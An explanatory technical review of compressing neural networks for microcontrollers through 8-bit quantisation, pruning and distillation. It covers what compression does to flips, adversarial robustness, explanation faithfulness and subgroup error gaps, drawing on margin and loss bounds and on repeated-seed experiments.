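# Does compressing neural networks for microcontrollers preserve their robustness, explainability and fairness?

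## How networks are compressed for microcontrollers, and what accuracy leaves out

A microcontroller is a cheap, low-power computer on a single chip, used in devices such as thermostats, doorbells, hearing aids and factory sensors. TinyML is the practice of running trained machine-learning models on these chips, so that a device can recognize a spoken command or detect a failing motor without sending its data anywhere. Most of these models are neural networks, which are made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, the numbers that training adjusts, then adds up the products and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Engineers normally train the network on a much larger machine using 32-bit floating-point numbers. The trained network seldom fits on the chip, so they compress it.

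A compressed network is usually judged by its headline accuracy, the share of correct predictions over the whole ordinary test set. Compression counts as a success if this accuracy is close to that of the uncompressed original, called the parent model. But a compressed network can have nearly the same accuracy as its parent and still perform worse in background noise, be more vulnerable to deliberate tampering, base its predictions on different features of the input, or make more mistakes on one group of people.

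### What fits on the chip

A microcontroller stores the program and the network's weights permanently in flash memory, and holds the activations in a much smaller working memory while the network runs. *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (Saha, Sandha and Srivastava, 2022) describes a typical chip as having 128 kB of working memory and 1 MB of flash. The phone in its comparison has 4 GB and 64 GB, more than thirty thousand times as much of each. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 32 to 512 kB for working memory, with flash often under 1 MB.

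Microcontroller memory limits are rising. *Bringing ExecuTorch to Arm Cortex-M CPUs* (Ascani, Lundell and colleagues, 2026) puts flash at single-digit megabytes, though working memory is still often less than 1 MB. *AI developer runs 28.9-million-parameter model on $10 ESP32-S3 microcontroller* (Killian, 2026) describes a hobby project that relied on 16 MB of flash, far more than most products have.

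The field's standard benchmark tasks come from MLPerf Tiny, a suite that Banbury, Janapa Reddi and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark*. Each task has a dataset, a reference network and a minimum score.

| Task | Data | Reference network | Size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | Speech Commands, 10 words plus "unknown" and "silence" | Small convolutional network (DS-CNN) | 52.5 KB | 90% accuracy |
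| Person detection | Photographs at 96×96 pixels, person or no person | MobileNetV1 at quarter width | 325 KB | 80% accuracy |
| Image classification | CIFAR-10, ten classes at 32×32 pixels | Cut-down ResNet | 96 KB | 85% accuracy |
| Anomaly detection | Sounds of toy cars, normal and faulty | Fully connected autoencoder | 270 KB | AUC of 0.85 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty sound gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. These networks run comfortably on current chips. Ascani and colleagues timed four of the suite's models on a single Cortex-M55 core, and each took at most 21.5 milliseconds and used less than 90 KiB of working memory.

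*Benchmark Suite Results*, the current list from MLCommons, the consortium that maintains the suite, adds a fifth task, spotting a wake word in continuous audio. A model passes if it has at most eight false alarms and at most eight misses. This is the only one of the five pass marks that counts different kinds of error separately, and none of them checks results separately for different groups of speakers or photographed people.

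### Rounding to 8 bits

Quantising a network means storing its weights, and usually its activations, as low-precision integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. The standard choice is 8-bit integers (int8). The keyword spotter's 38,600 weights take about 154 kB as 32-bit floating-point numbers and 39 kB as int8.

Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the scheme that most of this software follows. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) gives the rounding step, which in the notation used here is

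q = round(r/S) + Z

where r is the real value, q the stored integer, S the step size and Z the zero point, the integer that stands for a real value of exactly 0. To read a value back, compute S × (q − Z).

With S = 0.02 and Z = 0, dividing a weight of 0.437 by S gives 21.85, which rounds to 22. Converting 22 back gives 0.44, an error of 0.003. For any value inside the range, the rounding error is at most half a step, which here is 0.01. *Training Integer-Only Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) states the same bound. Z is normally 0 for weights. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers one of the main software formats, requires this and limits quantized weights to the range −127 to 127. With a step of 0.02, that covers real values from −2.54 to 2.54.

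The step size is set by the largest weight that has to fit. Suppose one stray weight in the same layer is ten times larger than the rest, at 25.4. The step must grow to 0.2, so 0.437 is stored as 2 and reads back as 0.4. The error is about twelve times what it was, and every other small weight in the layer is rounded just as coarsely.

Activations are harder to quantise than weights because their range depends on the input. In post-training quantisation, which converts a finished network without retraining it, engineers run a small calibration set through the network and set the ranges from the activations they observe. An input unlike anything in that set can push an activation above the top of its range, and the value is then clipped to the maximum. Accuracy on the ordinary test set will rarely reveal this, since that set tends to resemble the calibration set.

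With weights and activations stored as 8-bit integers, a layer runs almost entirely in integer arithmetic. The chip multiplies the weights by the activations, adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator, then scales the total back down with one precomputed multiplier. Some chips, such as the Arm Cortex-M0+, have no floating-point support, so integer arithmetic is the only practical option (Lê, Wolinski and Arbel, 2023, *Efficient Neural Networks for Tiny Machine Learning*). It is also faster. *Edge Impulse* (2022), which describes a development platform of that name, reports timings for a keyword spotter on three boards. The int8 version ran 8.9 times faster than the floating-point one on an Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, 5.1 times faster on a Raspberry Pi Pico and 2.1 times faster on an ESP-EYE.

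Jacob and colleagues found that converting a finished network works well enough for large models but significantly reduces accuracy in small ones. They attributed this to two problems. The first is stray large weights, as in the example above. The second is that all the channels in a layer (each channel is one filter's output) must share a step size, even when one channel's weights span a range more than a hundred times wider than another's. Software has since dealt with much of the second problem. Google's specification gives each channel of a convolutional layer its own step size, which, according to the specification, greatly improves accuracy.

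The other remedy is quantisation-aware training, which simulates rounding in the network's forward pass during training but keeps full-precision copies of the weights, so that adjustments too small to change a rounded weight can still add up. Saha and colleagues recommend it for models of microcontroller size. The stricter "closed" division of MLPerf Tiny forbids retraining, so its results reflect post-training quantisation, the cruder method. The losses are modest. In Banbury and colleagues' experiments, quantisation lowers the keyword spotter's accuracy from 92.2% to 91.6% and the anomaly detector's AUC from 0.88 to 0.86.

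### Removing weights, or starting small

Pruning deletes some of a network's weights, and the simplest method deletes those closest to zero. Some retraining usually follows to recover lost accuracy. Sparsity is the share of weights removed. On a microcontroller, it matters a great deal which weights are removed, more than much of the pruning literature suggests.

Unstructured pruning deletes individual small weights, regardless of their position. It achieves the highest sparsity for a given accuracy, but often saves no memory or time on the chip. A matrix with scattered zeros takes up as much memory as before unless the software stores only the remaining weights and their positions. Daghero, Jahier Pagliari and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Software Kernels and Hardware Extensions for Efficient Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, put the break-even point at 75% sparsity for one-byte weights,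 each stored with a 16-bit row number and a 16-bit column number. The figure rises to 80% when the remaining weight's own byte is also counted. Short of extreme sparsity, the pruned layer is often slower than the dense original because the chip has to fetch the matching activations from scattered memory locations.

Channel pruning deletes whole filters, leaving an ordinary dense network with fewer channels that any microcontroller software can run. However, it loses more accuracy than pruning individual weights to the same sparsity. Daghero and colleagues work on a compromise that keeps exactly one weight in every group of 4, 8 or 16. Their routines run up to 2.1 times faster than dense ones when one weight in eight is kept, and up to 3.4 times faster when one in sixteen is kept, though on a multi-core research chip with software written for the purpose.

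Across the cases that Saha and colleagues collected, pruning shrank models 13.6-fold on average and lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, while quantisation shrank models 3.9-fold and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The comparison is not a fair one, because the pruned models were shrunk much more, but it does show why "compression" is too broad a term for asking which properties of a model are preserved.

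Distillation trains a small student network to imitate a larger teacher. Lê and colleagues give the usual training loss, which in simplified notation is

L = α × (student's error on the true labels) + (1 − α) × (distance between teacher's and student's outputs)

where α sets the balance, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A temperature setting flattens both sets of probabilities first, so that the teacher's minor doubts carry more weight. If the teacher gives a recording 70% for "go" and 25% for "no", the student learns that the two sound alike, which the bare label "go" would never have taught it. The student is an ordinary network and needs no special support on the chip.

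Engineers can also choose an architecture that is small from the start. The keyword spotter and MobileNet both use depthwise separable convolution, which filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels in a second step that needs little computation. Saha and colleagues report that this takes seven to nine times less memory than a standard convolution. Engineers now also use automated searches to look for the most accurate architecture within a given memory limit.

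The available software also limits which compression methods are realistic. The toolchain that Ascani and colleagues describe produces int8 networks because the underlying Arm library is designed for them. Saha and colleagues note that TensorFlow Lite Micro, a common alternative, does not support arbitrary bit-widths, and that most microcontrollers cannot fully exploit weights of fewer than eight bits. A typical deployed model is therefore a small dense int8 network, perhaps distilled from a teacher network or with some channels pruned. Experiments with 90% unstructured sparsity or 2-bit weights test forms of compression that most of these devices cannot use.

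### The properties at stake

The simplest way to see what compression has changed is to count flips, which are inputs on which the compressed model and the original predict different classes. Some flips turn a right answer wrong, some turn a wrong answer right, and some replace one wrong answer with another. The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the first two counts, so accuracy can stay almost the same even when there are many flips of both kinds.

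They do cancel in practice. Fernandez, Valdes and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI*, compressed several image classifiers and recorded how often each agreed with its parent. They converted ResNet-152, a 233 MB network, to 8 bits with a method that sets activation ranges at run time. Accuracy went from 89.08% to 88.96%, a fall of 0.12 points, while 2.04% of the predictions flipped, seventeen times as many. (They ran their networks on Nvidia Jetson boards and a Raspberry Pi 5, machines with gigabytes of memory. None of it ran on a microcontroller.)

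Robustness to distribution shift is how well a model works on inputs that differ from its training data, such as blurred pictures, noisy recordings or data from a new room. It is commonly measured as accuracy on a corrupted copy of the test set, usually averaged over several kinds and strengths of corruption. Compression has reduced robustness if the compressed model loses more accuracy than the original on the same corrupted inputs. If both lose twenty points, the original network was already fragile.

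Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make a model err. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has made the most damaging changes it can find within a fixed limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel. If the attack is weak, this figure overstates robustness. Most attacks follow the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the model's error most, but rounding turns a smooth function into a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. An 8-bit model can therefore look robust merely because the attack had no useful gradient to follow, a problem called gradient masking. One check is a transferred attack, which tests one model on adversarial examples made using the other, often the parent.

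An explanation is usually a map that scores each pixel or moment of sound by its influence on the prediction. Explanation similarity measures how closely the compressed model's map matches its parent's for the same input, for example by correlating the two. Faithfulness measures whether the map identifies the features that drive the model it explains. A typical test is to delete the highest-scoring features and measure how far the model's confidence falls. If compression has made a network rely on different features, a faithful map should differ from the parent's, so high similarity would suggest that the map is unfaithful.

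The subgroup gap is the difference in a performance measure between groups of people or cases, such as the difference between a keyword spotter's error rates for men and for women. Overall accuracy hides this gap more than it hides any other property.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, 9,500 from group A and 500 from group B. The uncompressed network gets 5% of group A and 10% of group B wrong, which is 475 errors plus 50, for an accuracy of 94.75%. Compression then doubles the errors on group B and leaves those on group A unchanged. Group B's error rate rises to 20% and the gap between the groups grows from 5 percentage points to 15, but accuracy falls only half a point, to 94.25%.

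The keyword spotter in MLPerf Tiny lost more than half a percentage point of accuracy when it was quantised, which is no cause for alarm. But the benchmark's accuracy figure doesn't show whether the loss fell evenly on all speakers, and the pass mark of 90% allows further losses. On the 1,000 recordings that Banbury and colleagues selected for testing devices, the int8 model got 91.7% right, so it could make 17 more errors and still pass. If 50 of those recordings came from people with an uncommon accent, all 17 errors could fall on them, raising their error rate by 34 percentage points. The image-classification test is too small to detect such uneven losses reliably, because it has only about 20 pictures in each of its ten classes, and a single picture moves a class's accuracy by about five points.

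### Compared with what?

A compressed model can be called less robust or less fair only relative to a baseline, and studies use different baselines.

Most studies compare the compressed network with the original network. This isolates the effect of compression, which is what researchers want to know. But the comparison can be irrelevant to someone building a doorbell, because the doorbell could not run the original network anyway.

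For someone building a device, the realistic alternative to a compressed network is a small one trained from scratch to fit the same memory. The compressed network may do better than that one even if it does worse than the original. Small networks also have drawbacks of their own. Saha and colleagues cite work on recognising physical activity in which lightweight models lost 11.8% more accuracy than conventional ones under the same shift in the test data. Compression may not have caused any of that extra loss. When a study compares a large original network with a small compressed one, the difference may come from size rather than compression.

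Another useful baseline is the parent network retrained from a different random seed. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the data at random, so two runs of the same recipe produce networks that are about equally accurate but disagree on some inputs. Fernandez and colleagues' pruned ResNet-152 disagreed with its parent on 9.12% of images. If two separately trained copies of ResNet-152 disagreed on 8%, pruning would have changed the predictions little more than retraining does, whereas a figure of 2% would mean that pruning changed them far more. A minority group's error rate may also vary by several points from seed to seed, so comparing one parent with one compressed network cannot show whether compression harmed that group.

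Flips can still harm users despite the seed comparison, because a device may no longer recognize a user's speech after an update.

### Why large networks are a poor guide

Much of the evidence on compression comes from networks hundreds or thousands of times larger than a microcontroller can hold. Jacob and colleagues argued in 2017 that the networks researchers most often tested on were over-parameterised by design, so shrinking them proved little. Fernandez and colleagues' pruning results quantify this concern. They removed whole filters from three networks, all trained on a 100-class version of the ImageNet photograph collection, and for each network kept the setting with the best trade-off between size and accuracy.

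| Network | Size before and after | Compression | Accuracy before and after | Points lost | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 233.2 → 98.5 MB | 2.37x | 89.08% → 87.22% | 1.86 | 9.12% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 31.3 → 25.6 MB | 1.20x | 91.18% → 87.12% | 4.06 | 10.52% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.4 → 6.8 MB | 1.38x | 87.80% → 78.82% | 8.98 | 18.24% |

MobileNet-V2 lost nearly five times as much accuracy as ResNet-152 for a much smaller saving. This is probably because many of ResNet-152's filters do overlapping work, so those that remain can make up for those removed. MobileNet-V2 was already designed to have little of this redundancy. The networks in MLPerf Tiny are at least ten times smaller than MobileNet-V2. There is no obvious reason for the trend to reverse below 9 MB, though results from these three networks cannot prove that it continues.

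Size does not fully explain how much accuracy a network loses. The same 8-bit conversion lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 0.12 points and MobileNet-V2's by 0.98, but EfficientNet-B2, the middle network by size, fell from 91.18% to 11.08%. Some architectures contain operations that are very sensitive to rounding.

So results from large networks can be misleading for microcontroller models. They probably understate the harm a given amount of pruning would do to a small model, which has less spare capacity. But they may overstate the harm to a typical microcontroller model, which is often quantized to int8 and not pruned. A pruned ResNet-152, for example, is a poor guide to a 50 KB keyword spotter because it differs in both size and compression method.

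## Theory: what mathematical analysis predicts

Most mathematical work on compression treats it as a small change to the weights. If θ is the list of the original network's weights, the compressed network's weights are θ + d. Rounding to 8 bits moves each weight by at most half a rounding step, so every entry of d is small. Pruning sets some weights to zero, so d cancels those weights and is zero elsewhere. The length of the change, |d|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Researchers then study which inputs' predictions a change of a given length can flip, and whether it does more damage for one group of people or cases than for others.

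### Why small margins flip first

A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. An input's margin is the difference between its two highest scores. Compression changes the predicted class only if it shifts the scores enough to erase that margin.

*Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiseleva, 2026) gives the simplest condition for an input to keep its label after compression. If compression changes no score by more than η, an input keeps its label when its margin, the gap between its top two scores, is above 2η. This is because at worst the top score falls by η and the runner-up rises by η. For example, if rounding changes scores by at most 0.1, an input with top scores of 3.0 and 2.5 keeps its label, but the label of one with top scores of 3.0 and 2.9 may change.

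Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, put the condition in terms of the weights. They use a Lipschitz constant K, which is the furthest the scores can move for each unit of change in the weights. They prove that d can flip an input only if

margin ≤ √2 × K × |d|

With K = 5 and |d| = 0.1, every input with a margin above 0.71 is safe. The result holds for any architecture and for changes spread over many layers. But nobody knows K exactly for a trained network, and if the estimate is too low, the guarantee may not hold.

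A third version suits rounding best, because it limits the change in each weight separately. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) shows that if every weight in the last layer moves by up to ε, the margin can fall by at most 2ε times the sum of the activations entering that layer. With 64 activations of 0.5 each and ε = 0.01, the half-step from the earlier rounding example, the margin can fall by up to 0.64. It falls that far only if every rounding error lowers it. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and a typical shift is about 0.03. For earlier layers, the bound also multiplies the error by a measure of the size of each later layer's weights, so it can become very loose in a deep network.

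Small-margin inputs are also the ones on which a flip reduces accuracy the least. Suppose a keyword spotter gives a recording 52% for "go" and 48% for "no", and that its probabilities are reliable. A flip then lowers the chance of a right answer from 52% to 48%, so a hundred such flips add only about four errors. A larger d flips more inputs, including some on which the parent was more likely to be right. While changes are small, doubling d roughly doubles the number of flips but quadruples the loss of accuracy, so accuracy is a poor early warning of flips.

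Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, found this pattern in ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. One int8 conversion flipped 4.07% of 7,854 photographs, about 320 of them, while accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. The conversion corrected 102 of the parent's errors and introduced 114 new ones, and the remaining hundred or so flips replaced one wrong answer with another. The margin predicted the flips well. Across four int8 conversions of this network, a randomly chosen flipped photograph had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one 90% to 97% of the time. (Rane ran the converted models on ordinary processors and graphics chips, not on microcontrollers.)

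The argument also gives a way to count flips. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives the approximation

share of flips ≈ ½ × (density of inputs near zero margin) × (average shift in margin)

The factor of one half is there because compression raises margins about as often as it lowers them, and only a lower margin can produce a flip. If the density is 0.2 per unit of margin and the average shift is 0.1, about 1% of inputs flip. In language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, typical flip counts were 0.93 to 1.09 times the prediction, depending on the text. Those models are at least 25,000 times larger than the MLPerf Tiny keyword spotter, but the counting argument does not depend on size. The small-change approximation held from 8 bits down to 5 and for most 4-bit models. It failed at 2 bits, where 94% to 100% of decisions flipped.

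Kiseleva's experiments on a much smaller network show how it fails. She rounded the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier, left its activations in floating point, and separately examined the 20% of test images with the smallest margins. Rounding to 8 bits changed about 0.8% of all predictions. The last column below is derived from the two before it.

| Bits per weight | Flips, all images | Flips, lowest-margin fifth | Share of all flips that fall in that fifth |
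|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.4% | 16.9% | Nearly all |
| 4 | 11.8% | 39.8% | 67% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 53.5% | 41% |

At 3 bits, most flips occur on inputs that the parent classified by a wide margin. Rane found a similar pattern at 8 bits in two networks designed for phones, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0. Int8 conversion lowered their accuracy by 2.6 to 84 points, depending on the software, and the margin predicted less reliably which images flipped. These compact designs resemble microcontroller models more than ResNet-50 does, so 8-bit storage alone does not guarantee that the effects of conversion will be small.

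The margin argument also applies to counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision, such as the extra income that would get a refused loan approved. That change moves the input just past the boundary between the two decisions, where the margin is close to zero, so even slight rounding can reverse the new decision. *When Bits Break Recourse* (Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues, 2026) measured this on census records. After a standard quantisation that used different bit-widths in different layers, 12.1% of the changes that had worked on the parent no longer worked.

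### A bound on the loss to each group

If one group's inputs tend to have small margins, compression should harm that group more. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives a bound that expresses this in terms of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss is low when the network gives the right class a high probability.

Write J(θ) for the average loss over one group. Two quantities describe how J responds to a change in the weights. The gradient g gives the direction in which the group's loss rises fastest, and its length |g| gives the rate. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. For a small d, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

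J(θ + d) − J(θ) = g·d + ½ dᵀHd + a remainder of order |d|³

The first term is largest when d points along g, and then it equals |g||d|. The second is largest when d points in the direction of greatest curvature, and then it equals ½L|d|², where L is the largest eigenvalue of H. Leaving out the remainder,

added loss ≤ |g||d| + ½L|d|²

When |d| = 0.1, the bound is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 for a group with |g| = 0.1 and L = 10, and 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 for a group with |g| = 0.5 and L = 40. If harsher compression doubles |d|, the bounds rise to 0.22 and 0.90, and the gap between them more than triples, from 0.19 to 0.68.

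g need not be zero at a minimum of the total loss, where training is supposed to end. The gradient of the total loss is zero there, but it is an average of the groups' gradients, weighted by group size, and these can cancel without any of them being zero. With 9,500 training examples from group A and 500 from group B, they cancel only if group B's gradient is 19 times as long as group A's (or both are zero). Tran and colleagues prove this for two groups only. With three, two groups' gradients can cancel each other while the third group's gradient is zero, however few examples it has.

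Errors can also make g large. Tran and colleagues show that |g| is at most the average, over the group, of the prediction error multiplied by the outputs' sensitivity to the weights. For a two-class network, they find a similar limit on L, which depends partly on error and partly on p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The limit is therefore highest for groups on which the parent makes mistakes or has low confidence, which are largely the groups with small margins.

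Tran and colleagues checked these ideas on UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 face photographs. They trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, to predict the ethnicity label attached to each face, then deleted the smallest weights. The group labelled "White" made up 42% of the data and had small gradients, and accuracy on it held steady or rose as pruning increased. The group labelled "Others" made up 7%. It had larger gradients and lower accuracy before pruning, and lost much more accuracy as pruning increased. In ResNet-50, repeating one group's photographs up to 20 times in training shrank that group's gradient, as the argument about group size predicts.

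In these experiments the groups were also the classes the network had to predict, so a gap between groups may partly mean that some labels are harder to learn. A doorbell, by contrast, must perform the same task for everyone. In the network closest to a microcontroller model, a small one with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups instead narrowed, from 17.9 percentage points at 30% sparsity to 13.4 at 90%.

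### What an upper bound leaves open

The bound limits how much a group's loss can rise, but doesn't show that it rises at all. In the example, loss might rise by 0.05 for the group with a bound of 0.06 and by 0.01 for the group with a bound of 0.25, and both bounds would hold.

If d is at right angles to g, the first term vanishes, and if it points away from g, the group's loss falls. With two groups at a minimum, the gradients point in opposite directions, so to first order any change that harms the smaller group helps the larger one, and vice versa. This is consistent with the rise in accuracy that Tran and colleagues saw for their largest group, but the bound doesn't explain why pruning would change the weights in the direction that harms minorities. The curvature term doesn't account for the direction of d either, because L describes only the worst direction among thousands or millions.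 Loss can also rise without causing errors, since the network can become less confident and still be right.

Real compression tends to do much less harm than the worst case. In the compressed language models, flips reached a median of 16% of the upper bound that Felicio proved. Engineers can still use such bounds to rule out harm. If an input's margin exceeds Evans and Tanner's limit, that input will not flip, and some training methods aim to secure such guarantees in advance. Engineers can also use the expansion to choose what to compress. *FairCompressAgent* (2026) ranks possible weight changes by their estimated second-order effect on the worse-served group relative to the better-served one. It then evaluates the finished model in full, which is sensible because the ranking ignores the remainder and interactions between weights.

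### Two accounts of adversarial inputs

Theory gives reasons to expect quantisation to make adversarial attacks harder, and reasons to expect the opposite.

Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, argue from geometry. A network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class, and an attacker has to push an input over the nearest boundary. With coarse weights, the network has fewer places to put its boundaries. The regions should then be larger and a typical input further from an edge. To calculate the distance, Gorsline and colleagues assume that all regions are identical regular simplices (the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron) and that inputs are spread evenly inside them. They get

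average distance ≈ 1 / (2^(q + ½) × n^(3/2))

where q is the number of bits per weight and n the number of values in the input. Each bit removed doubles the distance, so going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies it by 16.

They tested this only in simulation, on handwritten digits, using a network with 100 hidden units and about 79,000 weights, which would fit on a microcontroller. The attack took a single step along the gradient. When it changed each pixel by more than about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, networks with fewer bits resisted better. Below that strength, networks with more bits did better, because precise boundaries helped ordinary accuracy.

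The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but not its size. For a 784-pixel digit at 8 bits, the formula gives an average distance of about 0.0000001, while changing every pixel by 0.01 moves the image 0.28. An attack of that size should have defeated the network almost completely, but it didn't. The formula also implies a 64-fold difference between 16 bits and 10, yet Gorsline and colleagues saw little change above 10 bits. They describe their model as a worst-case lower bound and say gradient masking may explain some of the robustness they measured.

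*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) reaches the opposite conclusion by following the attacker's alteration through the network. Each layer can enlarge the alteration, and if ten layers each enlarged it by half, it would grow to about 58 times its original size. Rounding the activations can then either erase the alteration or enlarge it further. With a step size of 1, activations of 2.40 and 2.45 both round to 2, which erases the difference between the original input and the altered one. Activations of 2.45 and 2.55 round to 2 and 3, which makes the difference ten times larger. In a network with 3-bit activations, Lin and colleagues found that rounding shrank the alteration when attacks were weak and enlarged it when they changed pixels by more than 3 levels out of 255.

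Lin and colleagues' main test used a Wide ResNet, a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 36 million weights, and a single-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. Under attack, the full-precision network kept 39.3% accuracy, the 5-bit version 30.2% and the 4-bit version 19.0%. Without an attack, the 5-bit version was only 0.1 points less accurate than the full-precision network. Attacks transferred from a separately trained network showed the same trend, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result. When Lin and colleagues trained the network so that its layers could not amplify disturbances much, quantisation no longer reduced its robustness, which is good evidence for their mechanism.

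*A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) applies the same reasoning to rounding errors in the weights. Each layer adds error, which later layers can magnify until the network misclassifies an input.

The two accounts can both be right, since Gorsline and colleagues rounded weights during training, when the network's decision boundaries could still change, and Lin and colleagues studied the rounding of activations. Neither describes ordinary int8 conversion well. An 8-bit activation has 255 steps, compared with 31 for a 5-bit one, so the rounding jumps that Lin and colleagues describe are about eight times smaller. Ordinary conversion also happens after training, so the network cannot learn new boundaries. In a small digit classifier that Kiseleva tested, 8-bit weights moved the boundary by a median of 0.002, and she estimated that 90% of images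 lay at least 0.18 from it. On this reasoning, int8 conversion should change adversarial robustness only slightly, in either direction.

### How small is the change in practice?

The count of flips and the group bound both assume that d is small. A rough calculation shows how well that assumption holds for different methods. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve and the rounding range extends four standard deviations on either side of zero.

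| Compression | Length of d relative to θ | Does the small-change theory apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Int8 weights | About 1% | Usually, but not in every compact design |
| 4-bit weights | About 16% | Sometimes |
| 90% sparsity, smallest weights removed | About 75% | No |

At 90% sparsity, d is about 80 times as long as at int8. The remainder in the group bound grows with the cube of that length, so it is around 500,000 times larger, and dropping it is no longer reasonable. Tran and colleagues' experiments at high sparsity may show real harm, but the expansion does not explain it. Retraining after pruning also moves all the remaining weights, which produces a network that the expansion around the parent was not meant to describe.

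The group bound covers only changes to the weights, but a microcontroller running an int8 model usually rounds activations as well. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) accounts for activation rounding by adding up the local errors that quantisation introduces through the network, including errors from clipping. Its bound is smaller at 8 and 6 bits than at 4. However, the average size of each local error depends on the network's inputs, so a bound calculated from clean recordings doesn't apply to noisy ones.

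The weight-based theory does not cover distillation, because a student network usually has a different number of weights from its teacher, so d cannot be calculated. Kiseleva's condition still applies because it depends only on the scores, but measuring how much the scores differ requires running both networks on the same inputs.

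## Experiments that train many models and compare their errors case by case

The bounds in the previous section show which inputs and groups compression could harm, but finding out whether it does requires an experiment. Comparing one compressed network with its parent is not enough, because the random seed also changes which errors a network makes.

That luck can have a large effect on fairness. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews studies in which changing only the seed greatly altered how fairly a model treated different groups. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six training runs of a speech model differed only in seed, and the spread in their results for Black speakers was 2.7 times as wide as the margin of error calculated from a single run.

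Researchers train many networks, often 30, at each level of compression to separate the effect of compression from chance differences between training runs. If 28 of 30 uncompressed networks classify a photograph correctly and only 9 of 30 compressed ones do, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the result describes what a compression method tends to do, while a device runs a single network, which can make errors that the average doesn't show.

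None of the networks in this section ran on a microcontroller, and nearly all are far too large for one.

### Which photographs pruned networks get wrong

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern that later studies follow. In the largest experiment, the researchers trained 30 ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at each sparsity level from 30% to 90%, gradually deleting the smallest weights during training. They also tested three kinds of post-training quantisation.

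A pruning identified exemplar (PIE) is an input for which the most common prediction among the pruned networks differs from the most common prediction among the unpruned ones. If 20 of 30 unpruned networks label a photograph "canoe" and 17 of 30 pruned ones label it "paddle", the photograph is a PIE, whichever label is right. The size of the majority doesn't matter. A photograph counts if the unpruned networks favor one label by 16 votes to 14 and the pruned networks favor the other by 16 to 14. It doesn't count if all 30 unpruned networks choose the same label and only 16 of the pruned ones do, even though nearly half the pruned networks disagree with all the unpruned ones.

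| Compression | Accuracy | PIEs, share of test images | Classes with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | | |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 3.6% | 68 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 4.4% | 170 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 6.1% | 372 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 10.3% | 637 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 4.0% | 58 |
| Int8 weights | 76.10% | 4.4% | 144 |
| Int8 weights and activations | 76.46% | 4.2% | 119 |

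The last column counts the classes whose change in accuracy differed from the change in overall accuracy, according to a statistical test with a 5% threshold. With 1,000 classes, about 50 would meet that threshold by chance.

The 16-bit row is the most useful one for interpreting the others. Storing weights in 16-bit floating point hardly changes a network, and accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, yet 2,019 images (4%) became PIEs. Hooker and colleagues appear to have trained a separate population for each method. If so, 4% is roughly how often two populations of nearly identical networks disagree. Both int8 conversions and the two mildest levels of pruning produced PIEs at close to that rate, so compression probably didn't cause most of them. At 90% sparsity there are about 3,100 more PIEs than in the 16-bit row, which is a real effect of compression.

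Int8 looks slightly worse by the class counts, which exceed the number expected by chance by about 70 to 90. Int8 conversion therefore probably shifted accuracy between some classes.

The effect nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. PIEs made up 1.1% of test images at 30% sparsity and 2.2% at 90%, and no more than two classes changed significantly at any sparsity level. Hooker and colleagues suspect the network had enough spare capacity for such a simple task.

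As expected from the margin argument, PIEs are hard to classify even for unpruned networks. The unpruned ImageNet networks classified 76.75% of all test images correctly, but only 39.8% of the PIEs found at 90% sparsity.

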